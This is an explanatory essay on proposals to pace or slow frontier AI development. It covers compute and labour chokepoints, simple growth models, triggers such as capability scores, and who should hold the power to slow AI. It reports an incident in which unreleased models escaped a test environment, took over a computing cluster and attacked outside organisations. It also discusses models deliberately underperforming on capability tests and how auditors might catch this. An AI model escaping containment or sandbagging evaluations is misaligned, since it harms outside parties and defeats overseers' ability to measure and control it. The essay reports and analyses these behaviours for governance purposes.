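# How AI development could be slowed or redirected, and who should have the power to do it

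## How frontier AI is built and what slowing it would mean

A frontier model is an AI system whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States. During 2026, these companies gave their models a growing share of the work of building new ones. If that continues, new models could arrive faster than people can test them. Many of the companies' employees now want governments to have a way to slow the process. How governments could do so depends on how models are made.

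### From chips to customers

Building frontier AI starts with chips. A company buys or rents computing power ("compute") in data centres that house tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. Compute is scarce, and every later stage draws on the same stock.

Researchers use part of the stock for experiments. They change something (the design of the network, the mix of data, the training procedure), train a small model with the change, and compare it with a model without it. Most changes don't help, but those that do are used in pretraining, a very large run in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors.

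The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, programming jobs or long pieces of work on a computer. Software or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The company's staff then get the model first. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the gap between internal use and public release at weeks to months. Some of that time goes to safety testing, but staff also use the model for their own work. After release, the company runs the model for outside customers, which is called external inference, and the revenue helps pay for more chips.

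These stages overlap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August–September and in September–October 2026. On that schedule, a company's researchers can use one model while the next is still in training.

### Where the loop closes

Internal use is the stage that feeds back into the others. The Institute for Progress divides the skills AI research needs into software engineering, which means writing the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", which means judging which experiments are worth trying. AI systems have progressed further in engineering. Anthropic's researchers found that their models now clearly beat humans given the same time on a long-running test of speeding up a model's training. The evidence on taste is more limited. In one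 open-ended project on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers, with five to seven days' work on each side.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an experiment that an ordinary user can repeat. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked a commercial AI system, in a single prompt with no real detail, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so without further help, then began improving the result when he asked. The small model was poor, as expected with so little compute. Conitzer concludes only that AI can carry out many of the steps automatically, and he does not claim that it can find radically new ideas.

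The share is larger inside the companies. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the company's September figure for its model Claude. "Leads" here still means work under human supervision. Anthropic's own post put the share below 1% in February and disclosed that its own models made the ratings, which is a reason for some care.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". The loop is "full" when no human takes part, and nobody has claimed to have reached that point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but may soon be able to. Partial automation is harder to classify. Conitzer asks whether the term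 applies when humans still do some steps but the whole process is much faster, which he says seems to describe the present. He also worries about a later stage in which humans only approve proposals they no longer understand.

### Pacing, pause, halt and redirection

"Slowing AI" can mean several things. One is *pacing*, which means controlling when models above a given capability level are developed, without necessarily stopping development. For example, Anthropic adopted a waiting period in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Development continues with older tools during the wait.

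A *pause* is a temporary stop to a named activity, with an end date or a condition for restarting. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. It asked all developers for a six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* lists Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories.

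A *halt* is a stop to frontier development with no fixed end. The institute's 2025 statement, which had more than 50,000 signatories according to the AI Safety Newsletter, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It is a borderline case because it leaves lesser systems alone and would allow the ban to be lifted once there is scientific consensus on safety and public support. But it sets no end date, and nobody knows whether or when those conditions could be met.

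*Redirection* moves people and compute from one use to another. For example, a company might move chips from internal experiments to serving customers, or engineers from training to security. Redirection can accompany any of the other measures. The Institute for Progress includes it in its version of pacing, which would set thresholds to identify research activities likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift resources out of those activities and into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. A "paced" frontier might still advance much faster than today's. Contrary to what many people would expect from the word, pacing would then limit a future acceleration without reducing the present speed.

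### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The word "pace" became common because of an open letter of 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. The letter asks for preparation and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, does not call for a stop or a pause.

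All the signatories counted were employees of frontier AI companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories on launch day, and the programmer and blogger Willison reported 1,324 by early August. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces a tally from the first evening in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Fist and Khan write that signatures came from every US frontier company, but Zvi found xAI conspicuously missing.

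OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This makes the letter look less like a staff revolt against management. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and linked this to recent politics. Anthropic had just suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials had pushed OpenAI into a staggered release of another model. The vagueness also let more people sign, since they did not have to agree on how bad the risks are or whether it is time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is extinction, complained that the letter understates it.

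The Institute for Progress separates three claims in the letter and notes that the signatories gave no specific justification for any of them:

1. Frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.
2. Automating it would pose serious risks.
3. Building the option to pace is a good way to address those risks.

The institute finds that the evidence supports the first claim but doesn't make it certain. Besides the results on engineering and taste, it cites the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The institute says that horizons on software tasks double about every seven months. That fits the long-run record, but in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, the evaluation nonprofit that makes the measurements, put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. In a simple forecast, METR predicts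 that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

The institute supports the second claim with qualitative arguments. Automation could bring dangers sooner, such as AI help with biological weapons, and reduce human oversight of systems that already misbehave at times. It could also give one company far better models than anyone outside it has. The institute thinks the third claim depends on what form pacing takes.

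A company could also automate all of its research and see progress merely continue on its present trend. The institute says this might happen if data runs short or if skill at problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to messier work. So it matters a good deal how fast the models are improving.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that Anthropic's Mythos model might mark the start of an acceleration in AI progress. In spring 2026 it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute could explain it.

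Sceptics could point to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark results into one Capabilities Index. Epoch found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, but linked this to the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Performance rose two to three times as fast among these models as among others. A new kind of model can cause such an acceleration without any AI doing research. If automated research were now contributing too, progress should have accelerated again, but the Institute for Progress reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.

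Anthropic was also cautious that month. It conceded in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less confident in a fuller, private version, where its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

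The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times as fast would surprise them. They estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

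METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Humans still run the process and use the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far more than the twofold increase in the pace of progress, so such self-reports are a poor guide to how fast frontier AI is advancing.

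Epoch's line is steady while METR's bends partly because they count different models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still see one step up at Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise. The unreleased models rule out that reading for Anthropic. METR's figure also depends on which companies it covers, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

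There are other reasons to treat the number with caution. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's own caveats that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually low. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

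Anthropic has since changed its position. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators it had met the doubling threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

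So the August finding of "not yet" is no longer Anthropic's view, and some acceleration at the company is now more likely than not. The size of that acceleration is uncertain, and no outsider has published a comparable study of another developer. It is even less clear whether the acceleration will become self-reinforcing. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

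A doubling at one company makes the vagueness of the July letter more pressing, though it doesn't settle whether anyone should slow down. Fist and Khan list what the letter's signatories left open, including which research activities pacing should cover and where the freed talent and compute should go. The signatories also didn't specify who would order a slowdown. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wants democratic processes rather than individual companies to decide the pace of progress, yet Anthropic chose its 14 days by itself and can change them without anyone else's agreement. Anyone building a capacity to slow AI has to decide which restriction to use and who should control it.

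## Finding the points where a restriction slows progress

A government could intervene at any point from the manufacture of AI chips to the release of the finished model to customers. The choice of point affects how soon progress slows and how easily a company can work around the rule. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists possible targets including the supply and allocation of compute, the use of AI in research, human researchers and public releases. The table below divides the process into eight points. Its timings are rough inferences from each point's place in the sequence.

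| Point | What a restriction slows | How soon | What can replace it | Visibility to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Growth in every use of compute | Months to years | Better algorithms, smuggled chips | High at the factory, lower after resale |
| Power and data centres | Growth in capacity, or all work at a site that loses power | Months to years for new sites, at once for existing ones | Sites elsewhere | High for large sites |
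| Training runs | Arrival of new models | Within one training cycle | Smaller or scattered runs, longer use of existing models per problem | Medium, with monitoring of large sites |
| Experiment compute | Discovery of better methods | Weeks to months | Fewer, better-chosen experiments | Low without inside access |
| AI labour | Coding and the running of experiments | At once | Older models, human staff | Low without usage records |
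| Human researchers | Choice of ideas, supervision | Weeks to months | AI systems, researchers abroad | Medium: the people are known, their work less so |
| Publication | Spread of methods between companies | Months | Leaks, staff moves, rediscovery | High for open papers, low for private sharing |
| Release | Outside use and revenue | At once for users, slowly for research | Internal use, investors' money | High |

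### Chips, power and data centres

Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to see. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. Most AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett suggests that governments could look for hidden sites using satellite images, power infrastructure and supply records. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they may leave no formal records.

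A limit on new chips works slowly because companies keep the chips they have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips doubles every seven months. If supply stopped today, companies would lose nothing at first, but after seven months they would have about half the compute they had expected.

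Restrictions on data centres would also mostly affect future capacity, and to some extent they already exist. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cutting power to an existing site would work immediately, but it would also cut off the site's customers.

### Training, experiments and research labour

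Governments could instead limit what companies do with their chips. Barnett favours a limit on large training runs because they are much easier to find than a finished model in use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a few are enough to run it afterwards. However, developers might spread a run over many small sites, find algorithms that need less compute, or get more out of an existing model by running it for longer on each problem.

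A limit on large training runs would leave most research unaffected. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly shape a public model. If only large runs were banned, researchers could keep looking for better methods and save them for later, which would add to a compute overhang.

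Limiting experiments would slow that search, but an outsider who can see a data centre can't tell whether its chips are running experiments or serving customers. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that auditors with extensive internal access enforce compute floors, which reserve a share of compute for named uses such as external inference.

AI labour is even harder to observe, and companies are using much more of it than before. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. To enforce a waiting period or any other limit on AI labour, auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this "with some iteration".

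Human researchers are easier to identify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and gives an informal, speculative estimate that a credibly enforced international ban would cut total research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, and thinks other countries might notice if a government recruited many of the best ones into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to take part, and limits on people would become much less effective as AI systems became able to do more of the research.

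### Publication and release

A rule on publication could require either secrecy or openness. Secrecy slows competitors who copy a leader's methods. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which a rival six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge. Gan calculated that figure from assumed catch-up times rather than measuring it.

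The AI Futures Project argues that requiring companies to do capability research in the open would give them less reason to do it, because each company would pay the full cost of its research while sharing the benefits with its competitors. But any discoveries they did make would spread faster.

A ban on releases is easy to check, since customers can see whether a new model is available. But a company's staff can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, without another large training run.

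The ban would eventually reduce revenue, and with it the money for chips. That effect may be slow because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investment pays for most of the spending. If sales fell, the company could also speed up internal progress by moving chips from serving customers to research. Outsiders would know even less than they do now about what its best models could do.

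### A simple growth model

The effect of a restriction on the speed of progress can be written as:

dA/dt = m·f(A)

Here A is capability, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The function f(A) is the speed of progress at capability A without a restriction, and it rises with A if better models speed up research. The number m is the fraction of that speed left after the restriction, ranging from 0 for a complete stop to 1 for no restriction.

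The time needed to get from capability A₀ to A₁ is the integral of 1/(m·f(A)) between those two levels. If m is constant, it comes outside the integral:

restricted time = (1/m) × unrestricted time

Every stage therefore takes 1/m times as long, whatever the shape of f. If a restriction halves the speed, a stage that would have taken a year takes two years, and one that would have taken a month takes two months.

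A hypothetical company uses 60% of its compute for research and would pass through three stages of capability in 12 months, 4 months and 1 month. A regulator cuts the research share to 10%. If the speed of progress varies with the square root of research compute, it falls to a fraction m = √(10/60), or about 0.41, of its original value, and the stages take about 29, 10 and 2.4 months.

The cut adds about 25 months, including more than 17 in the first stage and only about six weeks in the last.

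The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of any constant limit on the share of compute used for research. It thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when moving too quickly is riskier and the available models can contribute more to safety research. It also gives an argument for gaining time early. If companies can't protect their models from theft, staying at lower capability for longer limits what others can steal.

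To gain more time late, a regulator would have to reduce m as capability rises. Stretching the final month to 11 months, for example, would require an m of 1/11. Under the square-root rule, the company's research compute would then have to fall from 60% to about 0.5%, which is close to a pause.

A ban on releases could backfire under the same formula. If lost sales led the company to raise its research share from 60% to 80%, m would be about 1.15, so internal progress would be about 15% faster than without the ban.

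This example assumes that total compute stays fixed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a fuller version of the model:

dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

Here F is capability, φ(F) is how productive research is at that level of capability, x is the share of compute used for capability research, K is total compute, and ε is how strongly research compute affects the speed of progress. Gan sets ε to one half, which gives the square-root rule, and assumes K doubles every six months.

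At full speed, AI in this scenario goes from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months. The first half of the capability index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. The growth in compute also weakens a fixed limit on the research share. Gan calculates that a company starting a year late could follow the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute, instead of the half it would have needed originally.

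If compute grows at the same rate under the cut from 60% to 10%, the stages take about 21, 5.4 and 1.3 months. Each stage now comes later, when the company has more chips. The final stage lengthens by only about nine days, and the total delay falls from 25 months to about 11. To preserve the original delay, a regulator would have to keep lowering the permitted share or limit the absolute amount of compute.

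### Whether compute or labour limits research

The square-root rule is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If ε were one quarter, the same cut would stretch a 12-month stage to about 19 months. If progress were directly proportional to research compute, the stage would take 72 months. The true value of ε depends partly on whether a company can make up for lost compute with more labour.

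In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. This elasticity is the percentage change in that ratio when the relative price changes by 1%. A value above 1 means that compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily, while a value near 0 means that research needs them in almost fixed proportions.

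Their two models give opposite answers. The first counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models, and each experiment needs more compute as those AI models grow. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second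 estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

Whether AI labour can replace compute matters to a regulator. If it can, a company that loses experiment compute could use more AI labour to design fewer, better experiments. If it can't, extra AI labour would achieve little without more chips for testing ideas.

But AI labour also runs on chips, so a limit on all internal compute would reduce both experiments and AI labour, leaving human staff as the main substitute. A limit on experiments alone would let the company move the freed chips to AI labour. Until there is better evidence, limiting all internal compute is the safer way to slow research.

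*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) shows how much a limit on chip supply could slow AI progress if compute is the only bottleneck. In its model, halving the growth rate of research and training compute also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. The paper applies this model to OpenAI's own compute projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

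As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are roughly the same. The time horizon rose with training compute about as their model predicts, though they don't consider this decisive. The comparison covers only finished models, so it provides little evidence about whether AI labour could replace experiments. Their model assumes it can't, so the four-year delay is better read as an estimate of what happens if compute is the bottleneck.

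Cunningham and colleagues also call the evidence on substitution between labour and compute inconclusive. The best test would be to give research teams random amounts of each, but this is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How quickly better algorithms undo a limit

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. As it improves, developers can train more capable models under a fixed limit on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of the yearly improvement. The last column below shows how long each estimated rate, if it continued, would take to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

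| Yearly improvement | What the estimate covers | Time to undo a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 5.7 years |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 2.1 years |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 1 year |

Barnett's range goes up to 60 times a year. At that rate, the effect of a tenfold cut would last less than seven months. He also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a regulator couldn't count on undoing it later.

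All these rates come from a period when compute grew rapidly, and progress might slow without that growth. The lower estimates for small-scale training suggest that many improvements help mainly when developers have a lot of compute. In an extreme case, new algorithms would stop helping once compute stopped growing. But developers may have found methods that need a lot of compute because they expected more chips every year. A lasting limit would give them a reason to look for methods that need less. The historical rates are therefore a better guide to the effects of limiting large training runs, which would leave experiments unrestricted, than to the effects of cutting all research compute.

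Once AI systems do the research, efficiency also matters because it lets the same chips supply more AI labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds two conditions under which this could make progress accelerate with no extra chips or people. Each doubling of total research effort must at least double the AI labour that a given amount of compute supplies. AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold everything else back.

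His central estimates put the return on efficiency at 1.07, barely above the required value of 1, and the return on capability at 3.45. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he says this figure is not the probability of such an acceleration. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

Cunningham and colleagues are more sceptical, based on a rough calculation. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the recent figure at about 9%, even using the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported, which they think is too high. They add that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

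Neither of Tadepalli's conditions depends on how much compute there is. If they hold, a one-off cut in chips would delay the acceleration without preventing it, much as a constant m does in the simple model. But he counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for training or experiments could still stop the process.

In Tadepalli's model, restricting which tasks AI may do would work differently, because human work would remain a bottleneck. With his central values, reserving half of all research tasks for people would limit total research capacity to about six times what the human staff could achieve alone, however efficient the AI systems became.

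## Deciding whether and when to slow down

Any restriction strong enough to slow AI also delays its benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous faster progress would be and what people could do with the extra time. People who agree on both can still disagree about when to start slowing down.

### Why safety work needs time

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues that developers need time to learn how to make each new generation of AI safe. If they build the next generation too soon, they could lose control of systems able to kill or disempower everyone. AI can do some of the safety research, which helps because human researchers are scarce and slow, but that work still takes time. If AI speeds up capability research as much as safety research, safety work may never catch up.

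OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects roughly that. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he predicts that AI will help with monitoring and with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). He doubts that this progress will be fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pretraining as much as possible.

Estimates of the danger are mostly personal judgements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. The economics blogger Noah Smith, introducing an essay by Fist and Khan, worries more about AI-designed viruses. He thinks it may matter little whether a disturbed individual, a cult or an AI system releases them. On his view, slowing down could be worthwhile even if AI systems always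 obey their users.

Carlsmith mainly wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears. He doesn't conclude that development should stop today.

### What a year of delay costs

The Institute for Progress lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits that a slowdown might postpone. A 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Carlsmith discusses, tries to weigh such losses against the risk. Bostrom counts only people alive now and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives, so those who die during a delay would miss these benefits. He finds that a slowdown of a few years at most would be in people's interest, even if the initial risk is as high as 99%, because the best length of delay depends on how quickly the risk falls.

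A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Let R be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it now, and b the yearly chance of dying from something else. If safe superintelligence would remove that other risk completely, waiting another year is worthwhile when:

fall in R during the year > b × (1 − R)

Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If the risk of dying from AI is 20%, each year of waiting has to lower that risk by at least 0.6 percentage points to be justified. Bostrom uses a background risk of 2.5%, which raises the requirement to 2 points.

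Carlsmith also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. To include them, he replaces the individual death rate with the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. The risk from AI then has to fall by only 0.08 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of extra safety work would easily reduce it by more than that, though he is less sure about decades.

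By the same calculation, very long delays are harder to justify when the risk is already low. If R is 1%, removing it entirely would justify a delay of only about 16 months at Carlsmith's individual death rate, or ten years at his rate for civilisation. He criticises advocates who demand near-proof of safety without considering what happens in the meantime. The background risk could also change during a slowdown, rising if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build and falling if AI tools improved defences.

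### Other objections to slowing down

Some opponents of a slowdown fear losing a lead to less cautious rivals. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and he promises to stop if Anthropic no longer can. Zvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would recognise the moment to stop. Amodei also doesn't make clear whether he would support a pause that every country joined.

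Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power, especially if countries merged their AI projects to enforce it. He worries less about domestic regulation, since a regulator can stop an AI project without running one, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them.

Others think the evidence of danger is too weak. The Institute for Progress considers the risks plausible but hard to evaluate, and the best-known incident can be interpreted in more than one way. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. This looks like a loss of control, although Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to complete a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*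 (2026), Altman bases his case on rapid progress and the growing number of areas in which models outperform people, rather than on the incident.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accusing Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. This suspicion is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules alone, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

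Carlsmith asks people who dismiss the danger what evidence would change their minds. Advocates of slowing down similarly need to say what evidence should trigger a restriction.

### Choosing a trigger

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that rules written before anyone understands the risks may be badly designed and obstruct useful work, but that waiting for mature science could take decades. He favours "if-then commitments", in which a company says in advance what it will do if its models reach a given capability. The first versions will be rough, so he wants companies to publish them early and revise them often.

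A trigger has to specify the "if". The table compares five candidates.

| Trigger | What it could detect | How it can fail | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Models able to do dangerous work | Tests miss new abilities | Make the model underperform |
| Automation of research | Falling human involvement | Automation may not speed up progress | Keep people in charge on paper |
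| Measured acceleration | Faster progress | Shows up late and depends on the baseline | Choose a flattering baseline or leave out internal models |
| Incidents | Failures of safeguards | The first serious one may be irreversible | Fail to look for them or report them |
| Estimated risk | The danger itself | Assessors may be wrong | Mislead or pressure assessors |

Capability tests are the most direct way to find out what a model can do, but a company may prefer its model to score low to avoid a restriction. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability emerges. Auditors could also use AI to search the company's research records for signs that the company had trained the model to do badly.

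A simpler substitute is the amount of compute used in training. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company eventually wants to move to capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

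The share of research done by AI is harder to interpret. Anthropic's figure of 26%, for instance, is based on ratings by its own models. A low share could also be misleading if AI had taken over the most important part. Pachocki thinks AI could cause a sudden change by finding better pretraining methods, even if people still did much of the other work. If progress stayed on its existing trend, a high share could be a false alarm.

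Measuring acceleration avoids that false alarm, but the warning comes late, since a model has to speed up research before anyone can measure the effect. The measurement also doesn't show what caused the speedup. For example, OpenAI's pretraining results improved unusually quickly in 2026, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to earlier investments in research and compute, and partly to automation.

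Incidents are concrete enough to persuade people who distrust forecasts. However, a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so basing the decision to slow down on their number could penalize the most careful developer. A government that waits for a catastrophe before acting may also find that it is too late to act.

Estimated risk comes closest to what people care about but is the hardest to check. Zvi doubts that a legal requirement to publish risk reports would stop a determined company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping its own separate policy.

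### The Institute for Progress's if-then rule

Under the Institute for Progress's version of pacing, a company that crossed a risk threshold would have incentives to move its resources into safer work. The institute hopes that people who disagree about the future could all support this rule. Someone who thinks automated research will never cause a dangerous acceleration can accept the rule because they would expect it never to take effect.

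The institute hasn't chosen the thresholds or decided whether they should depend on the speed of research, the kind of capability it produces, or something else. This matters because measurements near a threshold can be too imprecise to show whether a company has crossed it. If the rule applied once AI had doubled the pace of progress, for example, METR's estimate for Anthropic would be near the threshold but too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed it, so supporters and opponents of a slowdown could both cite the estimate.

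The rule would therefore need to specify who has the burden of proof. If the company had to show that it was below the threshold, METR's estimate would trigger the slowdown. If the regulator had to show that the company was above it, research could continue. A lower warning threshold could help by giving both sides time to gather evidence before the main restriction applied.

Until there are thresholds, the institute wants the government to prepare in ways that would be useful even if automated research proved harmless. This preparation would focus on serious, irreversible harms and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating powers that officials are likely to misuse. The institute fears that without such preparation, a crisis could lead to crude measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres.

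### OpenAI's capability ceiling

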